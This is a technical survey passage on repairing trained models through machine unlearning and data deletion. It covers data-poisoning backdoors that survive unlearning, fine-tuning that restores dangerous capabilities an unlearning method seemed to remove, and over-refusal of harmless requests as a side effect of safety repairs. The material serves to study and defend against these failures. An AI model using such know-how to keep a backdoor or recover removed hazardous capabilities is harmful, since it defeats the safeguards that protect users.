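Most of the repairs so far changed the data and then retrained the model. Unlearning instead updates the finished model, and the usual target is the model that training would have produced without the responsible examples. If A is the training procedure, D the training data and C the examples to remove, unlearning starts from A(D) and the target is A(D∖C).

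Training involves random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so A(D∖C) is a range of possible models. An exact unlearning procedure would produce every model in that range as often as retraining does. A common weaker requirement is that, for any set of models O,

P(unlearning gives a model in O) ≤ e^ε · P(retraining gives a model in O) + δ

and the same with the two probabilities swapped. When ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact.

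Researchers first developed these methods to protect privacy. Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand that a company delete their data, but a model trained on that data may still contain traces of it.

The main advantage of repairing a model without retraining it is that it takes less compute, and how much that matters depends on the training stage that caused the failure. Xiao and Aranguri were able to repeat OLMo 2's preference training about 40 times, but hardly anyone could repeat pretraining to fix one failure. A small update might also leave unrelated behaviour unchanged, whereas retraining can change it through randomness alone. The formal target doesn't guarantee this, however, because any model that retraining could have produced meets it.

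### Training forwards and backwards

The simplest update is to keep training the finished model on the cleaned data. In the eight-label model, further training on the six 1s lowers the prediction from 3 to 1. Retraining without the 9s gives the same result, because the loss on the 1s has only one minimum.

Further training on only the remaining examples isn't a reliable repair, although it did help the image classifiers that Tanno and colleagues repaired. A large network may already fit those examples almost perfectly. Their gradients are then close to zero, so further training changes the network very little and leaves most of what it learned from the deleted examples in place.

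Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) show the problem in *Attribute-to-Delete*, using a linear model with 400 parameters and 100 training examples, five of which they wanted to remove. Less than 0.01 percent of the change the model needed lay in directions covered by the other 95 examples. Training on those 95 made progress in the directions they did not cover only because of a regularisation penalty, which pulls every parameter towards zero.

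Gradient ascent reverses training on the bad examples, moving the parameters to raise the loss on them. In the eight-label model, this lowers the prediction from 3 to the right answer, 1, and then keeps lowering it for as long as the updates continue. If the updates also include ordinary training on the six 1s, the prediction still passes 1 but eventually settles at −3.

The update should stop when the loss on each 9 reaches 32, its value in the retrained model, but nobody knows that number without retraining. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "missing targets" problem. In a real network, the right stopping point also differs between examples. The loss on a deleted example should hardly rise if similar examples remain in the data. Georgiev's group tracked individual images during SCRUB, a popular method that combines both kinds of training, and found that many reached the right point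 and then overshot it.

### One Newton step

For simple models there is a formula that goes almost directly to the right place. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, use it to delete examples from linear classifiers:

θ⁻ = θ̂ + H⁻¹g

Here θ̂ is the trained model's parameters, g is the total gradient of the loss on the deleted examples (with their share of any regularisation penalty), and H is the Hessian of the total loss on the remaining examples. Training stopped where the gradients of all the examples cancel out, so the gradient on the remaining examples is −g. A Newton step treats the remaining loss as quadratic and moves to its minimum by subtracting H⁻¹ times this gradient, which adds H⁻¹g to θ̂.

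In the eight-label model, H is 6 and g is 2 × (3 − 9) = −12, so the new prediction is 3 − 2 = 1. The answer is exact because squared error is quadratic. Koh and colleagues studied the same formula. The formula is impractical for finding a group to delete, but a developer who has already chosen one needs to compute only one matrix inverse.

Guo and colleagues also prove a guarantee, which they call certified removal. For any set of models, the probability that the update gives a model in that set must be within a factor of e^ε of the probability under retraining. The proof needs a linear model with a convex loss, meaning that the loss curves upwards everywhere and has no separate valleys, and a regularisation penalty that makes the minimum unique. After one deletion, the gradient that remains on the other n − 1 examples is then at most

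4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

where C limits the size of any example's gradient, γ measures how fast the curvature can change, and λ is the strength of the penalty. With more training data, the leftover shrinks. With repeated deletions, its upper limit grows in proportion to their number.

When data is removed for privacy, even a tiny trace of it left in the model could reveal that somebody's data was in the training set, so Guo and colleagues add a random term to the loss during training to hide the trace. A repair doesn't need the random term, because a trace that small would hardly affect the failure.

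*Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) finds that even in convex models, accurately deleting one example takes at least two Newton steps when the number of parameters is large compared with the amount of data. Language models have far more parameters, and their loss isn't convex, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. Newton steps on a language model would also need the same approximations of H that make influence scores unreliable.

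### Predicting the retrained model's outputs

Georgiev and colleagues get round the missing targets by predicting them. Their method, datamodel matching, works in three steps:

1. Estimate βᵢ(x), the effect of each training example i on the model's output for an input x. For this they fitted datamodels to many image classifiers.
2. Predict what a retrained model would output for x by subtracting the effects of the deleted examples from the current output: h(x) = f(x) − Σ βᵢ(x), where the sum runs over the examples in C.
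3. Fine-tune the finished model to minimise the squared difference between its outputs and these predictions, using all the deleted examples and a sample of the others.

Each example now has its own target, so the update can stop when it reaches those targets. But the result can only be as good as the predictions. In the eight-label model, fine-tuning towards the ordinary influence formula's prediction would settle at 1.5 instead of the correct value, 1.

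They first tested the third step with outputs from models they had actually retrained. The step took less than 5 percent of the computation of full retraining. A new model trained from scratch needed more than 60 percent of a full run to match equally well on the deleted images. The update also carried over to images outside the fine-tuning sample, which could be as small as 4 percent of the training set.

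To measure closeness, they compared 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones. For each image, they recorded the margin (the output for the correct class relative to the wrong ones) in every model, which gave one distribution for the unlearned models and one for the retrained models. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. They calculated it for deleted images, remaining training images and new images, and reported both the average and the 95th percentile for each group, because a good average could hide a few badly wrong images.

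In an older kind of test, an observer tries to tell the deleted images from ones the model never saw. A model that guesses at random would pass this test because it treats all images alike, but it would fail the comparison with retrained models.

Datamodel matching worked nearly as well with predicted outputs as with real ones, and it came much closer to retraining than the earlier gradient-based methods did. Several of those methods did worse overall than leaving the model alone. The match was poorest for some of the remaining training images. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning undid some of the original model's overfitting to those images.

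### What the predictions cost

The 5 percent figure excludes the first step, estimating the effects, which required training between 1,000 and 40,000 networks, depending on the accuracy wanted. Georgiev and colleagues leave this step out because one set of estimates can be reused for many deletion requests. That makes sense for a company that receives such requests every week, but a developer with one failure to fix would do better to retrain once.

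They also tried TRAK, which needed about 1,000 times less computation. Its predictions matched the results of retraining less closely, but still better than those of the older methods. But they say that even the most efficient attribution methods take at least about as much computation as training the original model. The predictions could still be useful for comparing many possible deletions before choosing one and retraining.

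All of these experiments used image classifiers with few classes. Extending the method to language models would take a lot of computation, because it needs separate predictions for many outputs, and a language model has one output for every token in its vocabulary. MAGIC's attribution is more accurate but would take even more computation. For each output, it would need several times as much computation as training the model.

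Unlearning can also be used for attribution. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure how much a group of training images, such as those in one artistic style, contributed to a generated picture. The method unlearns one whole group at a time and measures how much less probable the picture becomes, so it doesn't have to add up scores for individual images. On CIFAR-10 this was about 100 times faster than retraining without each group. Judged against retrained models, it also identified the most influential group more reliably than image similarity or gradient scores did.

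### Repairing a fine-tuned language model in seconds

*Trust, But Attribute* (Shubham, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) repairs language models after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Fine-tuning had made the models better at predicting text for their new task, but it can also make models less truthful, more prone to stereotypes or worse at moral judgements.

The first stage looks for the training examples responsible for failures on tests of these three qualities. It then picks a small, varied subset of them using a determinantal point process, which favours sets whose members differ from each other. A few varied examples may be enough because pushing a model away from one example by gradient ascent probably also pushes it away from close copies. Repair by deletion would need to remove the near-duplicates too.

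The second stage applies gradient ascent to the subset within a framework called the proximal Bregman response function, which describes how the trained model would change if those examples counted slightly less. The framework penalizes moving the model's parameters or outputs far from their current values, which limits the overshooting that ordinary gradient ascent causes.

Influence functions for neural networks estimate the effect of a small adjustment like this one better than the effect of retraining. Here the repair is that adjustment, so the influence scores should predict its effect more accurately.

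Shubham and colleagues report improvements of up to 19 percent on the trustworthiness measures, while perplexity on the fine-tuning task worsened by at most 1 percent. The repair took seconds, compared with hours for retraining. A later version, *Enhancing Trustworthiness of Fine-Tuned LLMs via Regularized Subset Selection*, reports improvements of up to 21 percent, again with perplexity worsening by at most 1 percent.

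These are the best results across several models and three kinds of failure, so the typical improvement was smaller. Perplexity on one task is also a narrow check of whether the rest of the model stayed the same. Still, the repair takes seconds, so a developer can try many subsets and update strengths much faster than by retraining.

### Poisoned data that survive unlearning

Experiments with poisoned data show that quick updates can be unreliable even with a complete list of the bad examples. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, planted altered examples in the training data of an image classifier and of GPT-2, a small language model. They then ran eight unlearning methods with the full list of poisoned examples and up to 10 percent of the original training computation.

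One attack altered CIFAR-10 training images to lower the classifier's overall accuracy. The table shows test accuracy after some of the updates, for two amounts of poison.

| Update | 750 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Further training on the clean images | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 49.9% | 43.3% |
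| Gradient ascent | 10% | 10% |
| Full retraining without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Further training worked almost as well as full retraining, while the other three updates were worse than leaving the model unchanged. Gradient ascent reduced the ten-class classifier to chance accuracy.

Further training was much less effective against attacks with a specific target. In one attack, the poisoned images were meant to make the classifier mislabel particular test images. After further training, the classifier's general accuracy recovered, but it typically kept mislabeling those images. In GPT-2, the poison made the model misjudge film reviews that contained a trigger word, and none of the methods tested removed the effect completely. Success on one model also did not reliably predict success on another. For example, gradient ascent reduced targeted poisoning in the image classifier but not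 in GPT-2.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. Poisoned examples move the model further than ordinary examples do, so undoing their effect takes more steps than the budget allows. They also move it in directions that the clean data don't cover, so training on clean data can't move it back. Experiments with linear and logistic regression support both explanations, and the second agrees with what Georgiev and colleagues saw in their linear model.

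*MUBox* (2025) also finds that unlearning results depend heavily on the attack and the setting. One method preserved accuracy when unlearning 2,500 mislabelled images but not 5,000.

Attackers design poisons so that a few examples have a large effect. Accidental failures may therefore be easier to unlearn, but no one starts with a complete list of the bad data behind them.

### Behaviour that comes back

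An update can also hide a behaviour without removing it. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al., 2025) found that slight fine-tuning on unrelated examples restored most of the dangerous capabilities that an unlearning method had apparently removed. The unrelated examples couldn't have taught the model those capabilities, so it must still have had them.

This matters for repair because developers often keep fine-tuning a model after fixing it, and anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. Updates that penalise bad examples may be especially vulnerable to later fine-tuning. Coalson and colleagues trained models with a penalty on toxic tokens, and these models seemed to have learned to suppress toxic text. Later training could undo that suppression.

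The capabilities in Łucki and colleagues' experiments probably came from many pretraining documents, whereas a habit learned in a short fine-tuning run might be easier to remove permanently. Quick relearning also doesn't prove that the unlearning was poor. If a behaviour has a second source in the data, even a model retrained without the first source might regain it just as fast.

### When unlearning works perfectly and the failure remains

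A perfect unlearning method would turn a model trained on D into one trained on D∖C. If retraining without C leaves the failure in place, so would perfect unlearning. Unlearning saves computation, but it can't make up for choosing the wrong examples or too few of them. For instance, deleting Gemini's answers about dates didn't stop the model from doubting the date, so perfectly unlearning those answers wouldn't have stopped it either.

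Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, measured this limit by assuming that a developer had found only part of the bad data. They put a small patch of white pixels on 500 CIFAR-10 training images, 1 percent of the total, and gave them all the same label, so that the classifier learned to give that label to any image with the patch. They then retrained the classifier without the poisoned images that the developer had supposedly found.

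Retraining made no difference unless the developer had found at least 80 percent of the poisoned images. Even 100 poisoned images, 0.2 percent of the data, were enough to keep the backdoor working. Most of the unlearning methods tested also did badly because, like retraining, they train on the remaining data and so teach the model the backdoor again.

One method, selective synaptic dampening, did better than retraining. It estimates how much each parameter matters for the known bad examples and for the rest of the data, then shrinks parameters where the ratio of the first to the second is high. With only 50 of the 500 poisoned images, this removed the backdoor. It worked because it disables the part of the network that links the patch to the label, including what the network learned from the 450 images that nobody had found. A method that approximates retraining on the remaining data would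 keep the influence of those 450 images.

However, this also reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by an average of 8.9 points. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) introduced a version for cases where only some of the poisoned data has been identified, which reduced the average loss of accuracy in the paper's own tests from 5.68 to 1.41 percent.

Dampening also failed completely in Goel and colleagues' second test, which swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. In the backdoor test, a few parameters mattered up to about 800 times as much for the bad images as for the others. The highest ratio with swapped labels was below 200, which suggests that the confusion was spread over more of the network. Retraining did help, and it helped more as the developer found more of the mislabelled images. Broad habits in a language model, such as presenting both sides of every question,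 may be more like the swapped labels than the backdoor.

Another option is to use the known bad examples to search for the rest. *Delta-Influence* (2024), for example, uses influence functions to find poisoned data before unlearning it. Goel and colleagues warn that such a search may be impossible when few bad examples are known and the manipulation is hard to see.

Their experiments also assume that the known examples are a random sample of the bad ones and that all of them are bad. An attribution ranking guarantees neither, because its top examples are the ones with the most extreme scores, which may not represent the other bad examples, and some of them may be harmless. If the flagged examples include safe refusals, as in the data that Jiao and colleagues tested, dampening the parameters that matter most for the flagged examples could weaken the model's ability to refuse.

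## What else changes when data are removed?

Deleting thousands of training examples removes everything else the model learned from them. Retraining adds further changes, some of them random. Much of the evidence on these losses comes from pretraining, where researchers chose the text to delete or add using word lists, classifiers or a known source, not attribution scores. Their results show what a model can lose when data are deleted, but not whether using attribution scores to choose the data would work better.

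### Useful content in the deleted text

A model trained on toxic text learns both to write it and to recognise it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compared models pretrained with toxicity filters of different strengths. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying toxicity.

That loss can make a later repair harder. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on a constant amount of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and added between 0 and 25 percent of text from 4chan, a forum with very little moderation. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's activations away from toxicity while it writes. The table shows toxicity from 0 to 100 on prompts from the ToxiGen dataset.

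| Treatment | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Before treatment, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained without it, but after every treatment it was less toxic. Li and colleagues attribute this to how much the directions for different concepts overlap inside a network. They overlap because the network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions. In a tiny transformer trained on artificial sequences, the direction for a rare pattern overlapped less with the others as the training data contained more examples of it. If the direction for toxicity also overlaps less with the others, steering against it should disturb other concepts less.

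With steering, toxicity was lowest at about 10 percent 4chan text and rose beyond that. Strong steering also harmed prediction of ordinary text more in the 4chan model than in the clean model. The models with 4chan text had more training text in total, which may have helped a little. Still, a developer who deletes every example of a bad behaviour from early training data may find it harder to train against that behaviour later.

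Filtering has worked better for dangerous knowledge. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model until it stops refusing, so O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep certain biological knowledge out of a model. They made a list of specialist terms and deleted every document that contained at least two. This removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. Then they trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, repeating some of the remaining documents for the filtered models so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

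O'Brien and colleagues measured the lost knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of biology questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to complete an answer without seeing a list of options. Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text restored much less of this knowledge in the filtered models than in models with safeguards added after training. The researchers found no overall decline on general tests outside biology.

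The filtered models could still understand and use the missing facts when given them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers, and the models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. This weakens filtering as a safeguard, because a model with a search tool could look the facts up. But it also means that a developer who deletes useful facts by accident can partly compensate by putting them in the prompt.

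A word list also deletes plenty of harmless text. In the data for the last stage of training, O'Brien and colleagues' list caught 9.36 percent of documents. They tried having a classifier check those documents, and it would have deleted only 4.96 percent of the total, clearing almost half of what the list had caught. Their examples of harmless text with a listed word include advice to cover your cough to avoid spreading pathogens. Even a document worth catching may be mostly harmless, so *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters single tokens instead of whole documents. Its goal is a model that knows little medicine but nearly as much biology as it would without filtering.

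Most failures that developers want to repair are tendencies, such as sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests, rather than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits knowledge better because precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can be toxic without knowing anything precise. They tested another group's models, which were pretrained on data filtered for harmful content, and found that these were not consistently better than unfiltered models at resisting harmful fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Deleting data to change a tendency may therefore remove as much useful content as deleting data to remove knowledge, but with less effect on the target.

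### Losses that fall on particular groups

A filter that deletes a small share of a dataset can still delete a large share of the text by or about one group of people. The best-known case is C4, whose makers deleted every page containing a word from a list originally compiled to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that this filter disproportionately removed text in African American English.

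In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) counted documents in African American Language in C4 with and without the list. Their counts imply that the list removed about 8 percent of all documents but 37 percent of those that a classifier identified as African American Language. They also tested 16 newer automated filters, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans.

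The 37 percent is uncertain because the classifier was imprecise. Native speakers who checked a sample found features of the language in fewer than half of the texts, and some of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The word list also partly worked as intended, since a larger share of the texts it removed were offensive or stereotyped.

Removing more of one group's text than another's can affect how well a model serves that group. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found that several ways of making models less toxic also made them worse at continuing text that is in African American English or mentions minority groups. They traced this to the toxicity datasets, in which harmless features of such text often appear in examples labeled toxic.

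A more recent study suggests the problem persists, though its design makes the size of the problem hard to judge. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four pretraining filters on web sentences that mention people's gender or origin. A list of sexual words flagged 77 percent of the sentences about transgender people and 49 percent of those about cisgender people. It flagged 61 percent of the sentences about women and 47 percent of those about men. A list of slurs flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than those about cisgender people, because it lacks the relevant words.

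All of these sentences had already triggered at least one of the four filters, so the percentages don't measure how often the filters would remove text about each group from the web as a whole. Two annotators also read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged, but the sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

None of these studies used attribution scores, but attribution could easily lead to the same mistake if the scores reflect a text's subject rather than its effect. A search for the causes of racist answers would probably rank a lot of text about race highly, including text that argues against racism. Developers can check for this before retraining by comparing each group's share of the deletion list with its share of the whole dataset.

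### Refusing harmless requests

A repair that makes a model less willing to help with harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones that sound similar. The usual test for this is XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Many of the safe prompts use an alarming word in an innocent sense. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example "kill a process", which means stopping a computer program.

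The over-refusal rate is the share of safe prompts that a model refuses. A model that answers every prompt has an over-refusal rate of zero, so this rate needs to be read alongside the refusal rate on unsafe prompts. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports both for a model fine-tuned to give fixed refusals, which refused 9.2 percent of the safe prompts and 76 percent of the unsafe ones. GPT-4o judged the answers, because a search for phrases like "I can't" would miss a refusal that politely changes the subject.

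Ordinary ability tests won't show that a model has started refusing harmless questions. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defences against attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers. With either defence, the model refused less than 1 percent of questions in tests of science, maths and coding. On XSTest, which is designed to detect refusals of harmless questions, one defence raised the refusal rate by 8 percentage points and the other by 16.

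In the OLMo 2 repair, deleting the probe's top 30,000 pairs raised wrong refusals on XSTest's 250 safe prompts from 17 to 23, but deleting random pairs raised them to 22. The test is too small to show whether the choice of pairs mattered.

The pair with the medieval insult for Tobi rewards the model for complying with a request that sounds rude but hurts nobody. A model may learn from pairs like this to comply with harmful requests, but it may also learn where the boundary between harmful and harmless requests is. If a developer deletes them all, the model has fewer examples of borderline requests that deserve an answer, which could plausibly change how it handles such requests.

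Larger tests catch more of these mistakes. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduces a 580-prompt test that counts partial refusals separately, and a second version with multi-turn conversations. The usual tests use only one wording of each prompt, so *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) checks whether a paraphrase changes the model's decision. A repaired model could have the same over-refusal rate as before but be less predictable near the boundary between answering and refusing.

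### When deletion exposes other examples

The rest of the training data partly determines how much a model depends on any one example. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) showed this in *The Privacy Onion Effect* using membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training data. The attack works best on outliers, such as unusual or mislabelled images, because the model has to memorise them.

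Carlini and colleagues trained 200,000 small image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 to measure how exposed each image was. They then deleted the 5,000 most exposed images, a tenth of the dataset, and repeated the whole procedure. They set the attack to be very cautious, so that it wrongly accused only one in 10,000 images of being in the training data:

| Images under attack | Training images the attack identified |
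|---|---|
| All 50,000, before deletion | 1.5% |
| The other 45,000, before deletion | 0.1% |
| The other 45,000, after deletion and retraining | 0.6% |

The deletion made the attack only about 2.5 times less successful, instead of the expected 15, because images that had been safe became the new outliers. Deleting 5,000 random images had no such effect, so the smaller dataset wasn't the cause. Deleting the images 100 at a time and rescoring after each round didn't help either.

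The effect was local. Carlini and colleagues examined the ten images whose exposure had risen the most, excluding any with duplicates. For each one, deleting only the 25 images that had protected it most produced more than half of the rise. One photo of an unusual object can make a similar photo less distinctive, and if the first is removed, the model has to memorise the second.

This result applies only partly to repair. The attack measures how much the model's output on an image depends on having trained on that image, while a repair depends on how training examples affect other cases. The two are related, since more memorised examples typically influence the model more, according to *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation. But the experiment doesn't show that after a developer deletes the examples behind a failure, other examples will cause it again. It also used small image classifiers,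 whereas language models usually train on each pretraining document only a few times and so have less opportunity to memorise it.

A ranking of training data made before a deletion may be wrong after it. If a failure persists after the deletion, as Gemini's doubt about the date did, it makes sense to score the data again with the retrained model before deleting more from the old list.

Removing data can also directly weaken privacy. Attribution often ranks mislabelled and unusual examples highly, and the presence of these examples protects others from privacy attacks. If the dataset contains personal information, deleting these examples could expose people whose data seemed safe.

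### Answers that change because of retraining

Two models with almost the same accuracy can disagree on many cases. Churn is the share of test cases on which their answers differ. Researchers have used the term since 2016 for the changes users see when a company replaces a classifier with a new version.

Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, drew random samples from the training data for each of nine chemistry tasks, trained a small network on each sample, and compared the networks in pairs. On average, depending on the task, two networks differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 points but disagreed on 8.0 to 21.8 percent of the test cases.

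In a task with two possible answers, every disagreement means that one model is right and the other is wrong. If the churn is c and the second model is more accurate by d, then

newly wrong = (c − d) / 2 and newly right = (c + d) / 2

In one task, predicting whether a molecule blocks a certain enzyme, the two models disagreed on 16.1 percent of cases (c), and their accuracy differed by 1.8 points (d). So even if the newer model was the more accurate one, about 7 percent of all cases went from right to wrong while 9 percent went from wrong to right, and a comparison of accuracy alone would show only a small improvement.

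A case that goes from right to wrong is called a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong:

P(new model wrong | old model right)

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted these flips when language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters moved to their next version. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the old models had solved between 43 and 125 of the problems included in the count. Each new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved, or at least 8 percent in every update. The models always chose the most probable next token, so the flips didn't come from random sampling.

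The old model's confidence didn't fully explain which answers would flip, and none of the other signals Sheng and Lu tried worked best across all tasks and updates. So a developer can't safely assume that only hard cases will change.

A repair should cause less churn than this. Two of Prastalo and Jablonka's random samples shared only about 40 percent of their examples, while a repair usually keeps most of the data. The updates that Sheng and Lu studied were new releases, which can differ in far more than a few thousand examples. Restarting from a saved copy should also reduce churn. Some remains even with identical data, because the order of the examples and small differences between computers can change the result. Neither study measured churn in a language model retrained on nearly the same data, so the amount a real repair would cause is uncertain.

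Prastalo and Jablonka cut churn by 40 to 54 percent by training five networks on different samples and averaging their predictions. This takes too much compute for most language models. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes options from earlier work that need less compute, such as training the new model to imitate the old one while limiting the negative flip rate. In a repair, the new model should imitate only the old model's correct answers, or it could learn the failure again.

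### Weighing the repair against its costs

Rates on different tests can't simply be added up, because some kinds of request are more common than others. Suppose a model like OLMo 2 receives 1,000 harmful requests with a formatting instruction and 50,000 harmless requests that sound dangerous. Deleting the probe's 30,000 pairs lowered the rate of harmful answers by 4.8 percentage points, which would prevent about 48 harmful answers. It also raised over-refusal by 2.4 points, which would add 1,200 wrong refusals. The repair would be worth it if one harmful answer is at least as bad as 25 wrong refusals.

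That ratio depends a lot on the comparison. Compared with random deletion, the repair prevents 38 harmful answers and adds 200 wrong refusals, about five for each harmful answer prevented. The first comparison is the right one for deciding whether to release the repaired model, because users get all of the changes, whatever their cause. The second shows how many of the added refusals came from choosing those particular pairs, although here it depends on one XSTest prompt.

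Improvements elsewhere don't make up for some of the harms a repair can cause, so a net total is the wrong measure for them. A hospital that relies on a model for drug doses won't accept new dosing errors in exchange for better poetry, and speakers of a dialect the model now handles worse gain nothing when it improves for everyone else. It is better to set a limit on such harms in advance, such as a maximum negative flip rate on the important cases, and reject any repair that exceeds it. The limit has to be based on changes in individual cases because, as *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) points out in tracking the effects of prompt changes, newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones and leave the average almost the same.

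Other side effects are easy to reduce. In one version of their filter, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the deleted documents with ones that the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. A developer could likewise add good answers to borderline requests after deleting pairs that rewarded compliance. Churn is harder to avoid, but it comes with any retraining. If a new version is due soon, including the repair in that training run adds little churn, while a separate run for one rare failure makes users go through it twice.

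## How can a repair be shown to have worked?

If a developer deletes some training data, retrains the model and counts fewer failures, the deletion may have worked. A good test rules out the other explanations: training on less data can weaken a behaviour whichever data is removed, the new model may have done better by luck, or it may have become worse at answering anything at all.

The test has to start with retraining, because attribution scores only predict what retraining would do. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) warns against confusing the quantity a method estimates with the one people want to know, as can happen with influence functions. It also points out that when a model learns from its own output, as in reinforcement learning, deleting an early example changes what the model writes later, and so changes the rest of its training data. A calculation based on the original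 training record can miss this.

### A constructed example

In an invented example, a model fails on 8 percent of test prompts. A developer deletes the 5,000 training examples that an attribution method ranked highest and retrains the model once. The failure rate is now 6 percent, so the repair appears to have cut failures by a quarter.

The developer then deletes 5,000 random examples instead. They do this three times, each with a new random selection and training seed (the number that fixes the random choices made during training). The failure rates are 7, 8 and 9 percent.

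The three runs average 8 percent, so removing 5,000 examples makes no difference by itself. But their rates differ by up to two points even though none of them targeted the failure, and the targeted run is only one point below the lowest of them. If the choice of examples didn't matter, the targeted run would still have the lowest rate of the four a quarter of the time.

So the developer retrains without the top-ranked examples three more times, with new seeds:

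| Deleted examples | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7% | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| Highest-ranked | 2% | 3% | 4% | 3% |

(With these rates, the first run at 6 percent would have been unlucky.) If the choice didn't matter, all three targeted runs would be lower than all three random ones only one time in 20. Under the same assumption, a difference this large would occur less than half a percent of the time according to a standard t-test, which also uses the size of the gap. The size of the effect is less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2.7 to 7.3 points.

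A single targeted run at 3 percent would have been much weaker evidence, because three random runs give such a poor estimate of the variation that the 95 percent range for one more random run is about 3 to 13 percent.

Trying many repairs and reporting the best one causes a different error. If the developer tried nine repairs that did nothing, and the results varied as much as the random runs did, the best of the nine would average about 6.5 percent. The developer therefore needs to retrain the model with the best repair, using new seeds, and test it on new prompts.

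### Why more prompts can't replace more training runs

If the developer had tested every model on 10,000 prompts, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 5.5 to 6.5 percent for the first targeted run and 7.5 to 8.5 percent for the original model. The intervals wouldn't overlap, so the repair would seem to have worked.

But these intervals only allow for the choice of prompts. They estimate how often this particular model would fail on other prompts, and leave out how much another model would differ after the same training. If s is the standard deviation between training runs and v is the variance between prompts, the average over R runs and n prompts has a variance of about

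s²/R + v/n

More prompts reduce only the second term. With one run, the first term stays the same however large the test is.

The OLMo 2 results have the same problem. Xiao and Aranguri's intervals, which also account only for the choice of prompts, were 7.7 to 8.7 percent after deleting 12,000 pairs and 6.2 to 7.1 percent after deleting 30,000. These don't overlap either, although both deletions were random.

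A rough correction is to treat the baseline and the three random deletions as four repeats of the same training. The rate from one more run should then fall between about 4.8 and 9.9 percent. Seven of the nine targeted deletions in the main comparison gave rates below that range, so the main result still stands. The results of the other two, the probe's top 3,000 pairs and the gradient method's top 30,000, could be due to chance.

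Confidence intervals computed over prompts are enough for a developer who only wants to know whether one finished model is fit to release. The claim that the deleted data caused the failure is about training, so testing it requires several training runs.

### Randomness in the attribution itself

Two papers from 2025 make training randomness part of the definition of influence. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, ask whether deleting some data changes the result more than retraining on the same data would. In principle, this means training many models with the data and many without it, then measuring how easily the two sets of results can be told apart. If both sets follow bell curves with the same spread, a single number μ describes the influence. It is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations.

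In the constructed example, the standard deviation is about one percentage point. A deletion that lowers the average failure rate from 8 to 3 percent therefore has a μ of 5 (ignoring the sign), and one that lowers it to 6 percent has a μ of 2. With a μ of 2, about one run in six would land on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two averages.

Panda and colleagues estimate μ from gradients during a single training run, so their estimate is another prediction that needs checking. They also found that ordinary influence scores change from run to run. They trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of two images of the digit 1. One image got a high influence score when the network saw it early and a much lower score when it came later. Anyone testing an attribution method should therefore repeat both the ranking and the retraining with new seeds. The ranking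 doesn't need to be repeated when testing one fixed list of deletions.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) try to predict the whole range of models that retraining could produce. In a small regression problem, deleting one data point moved the average prediction the most. Deleting a different point changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between training runs.

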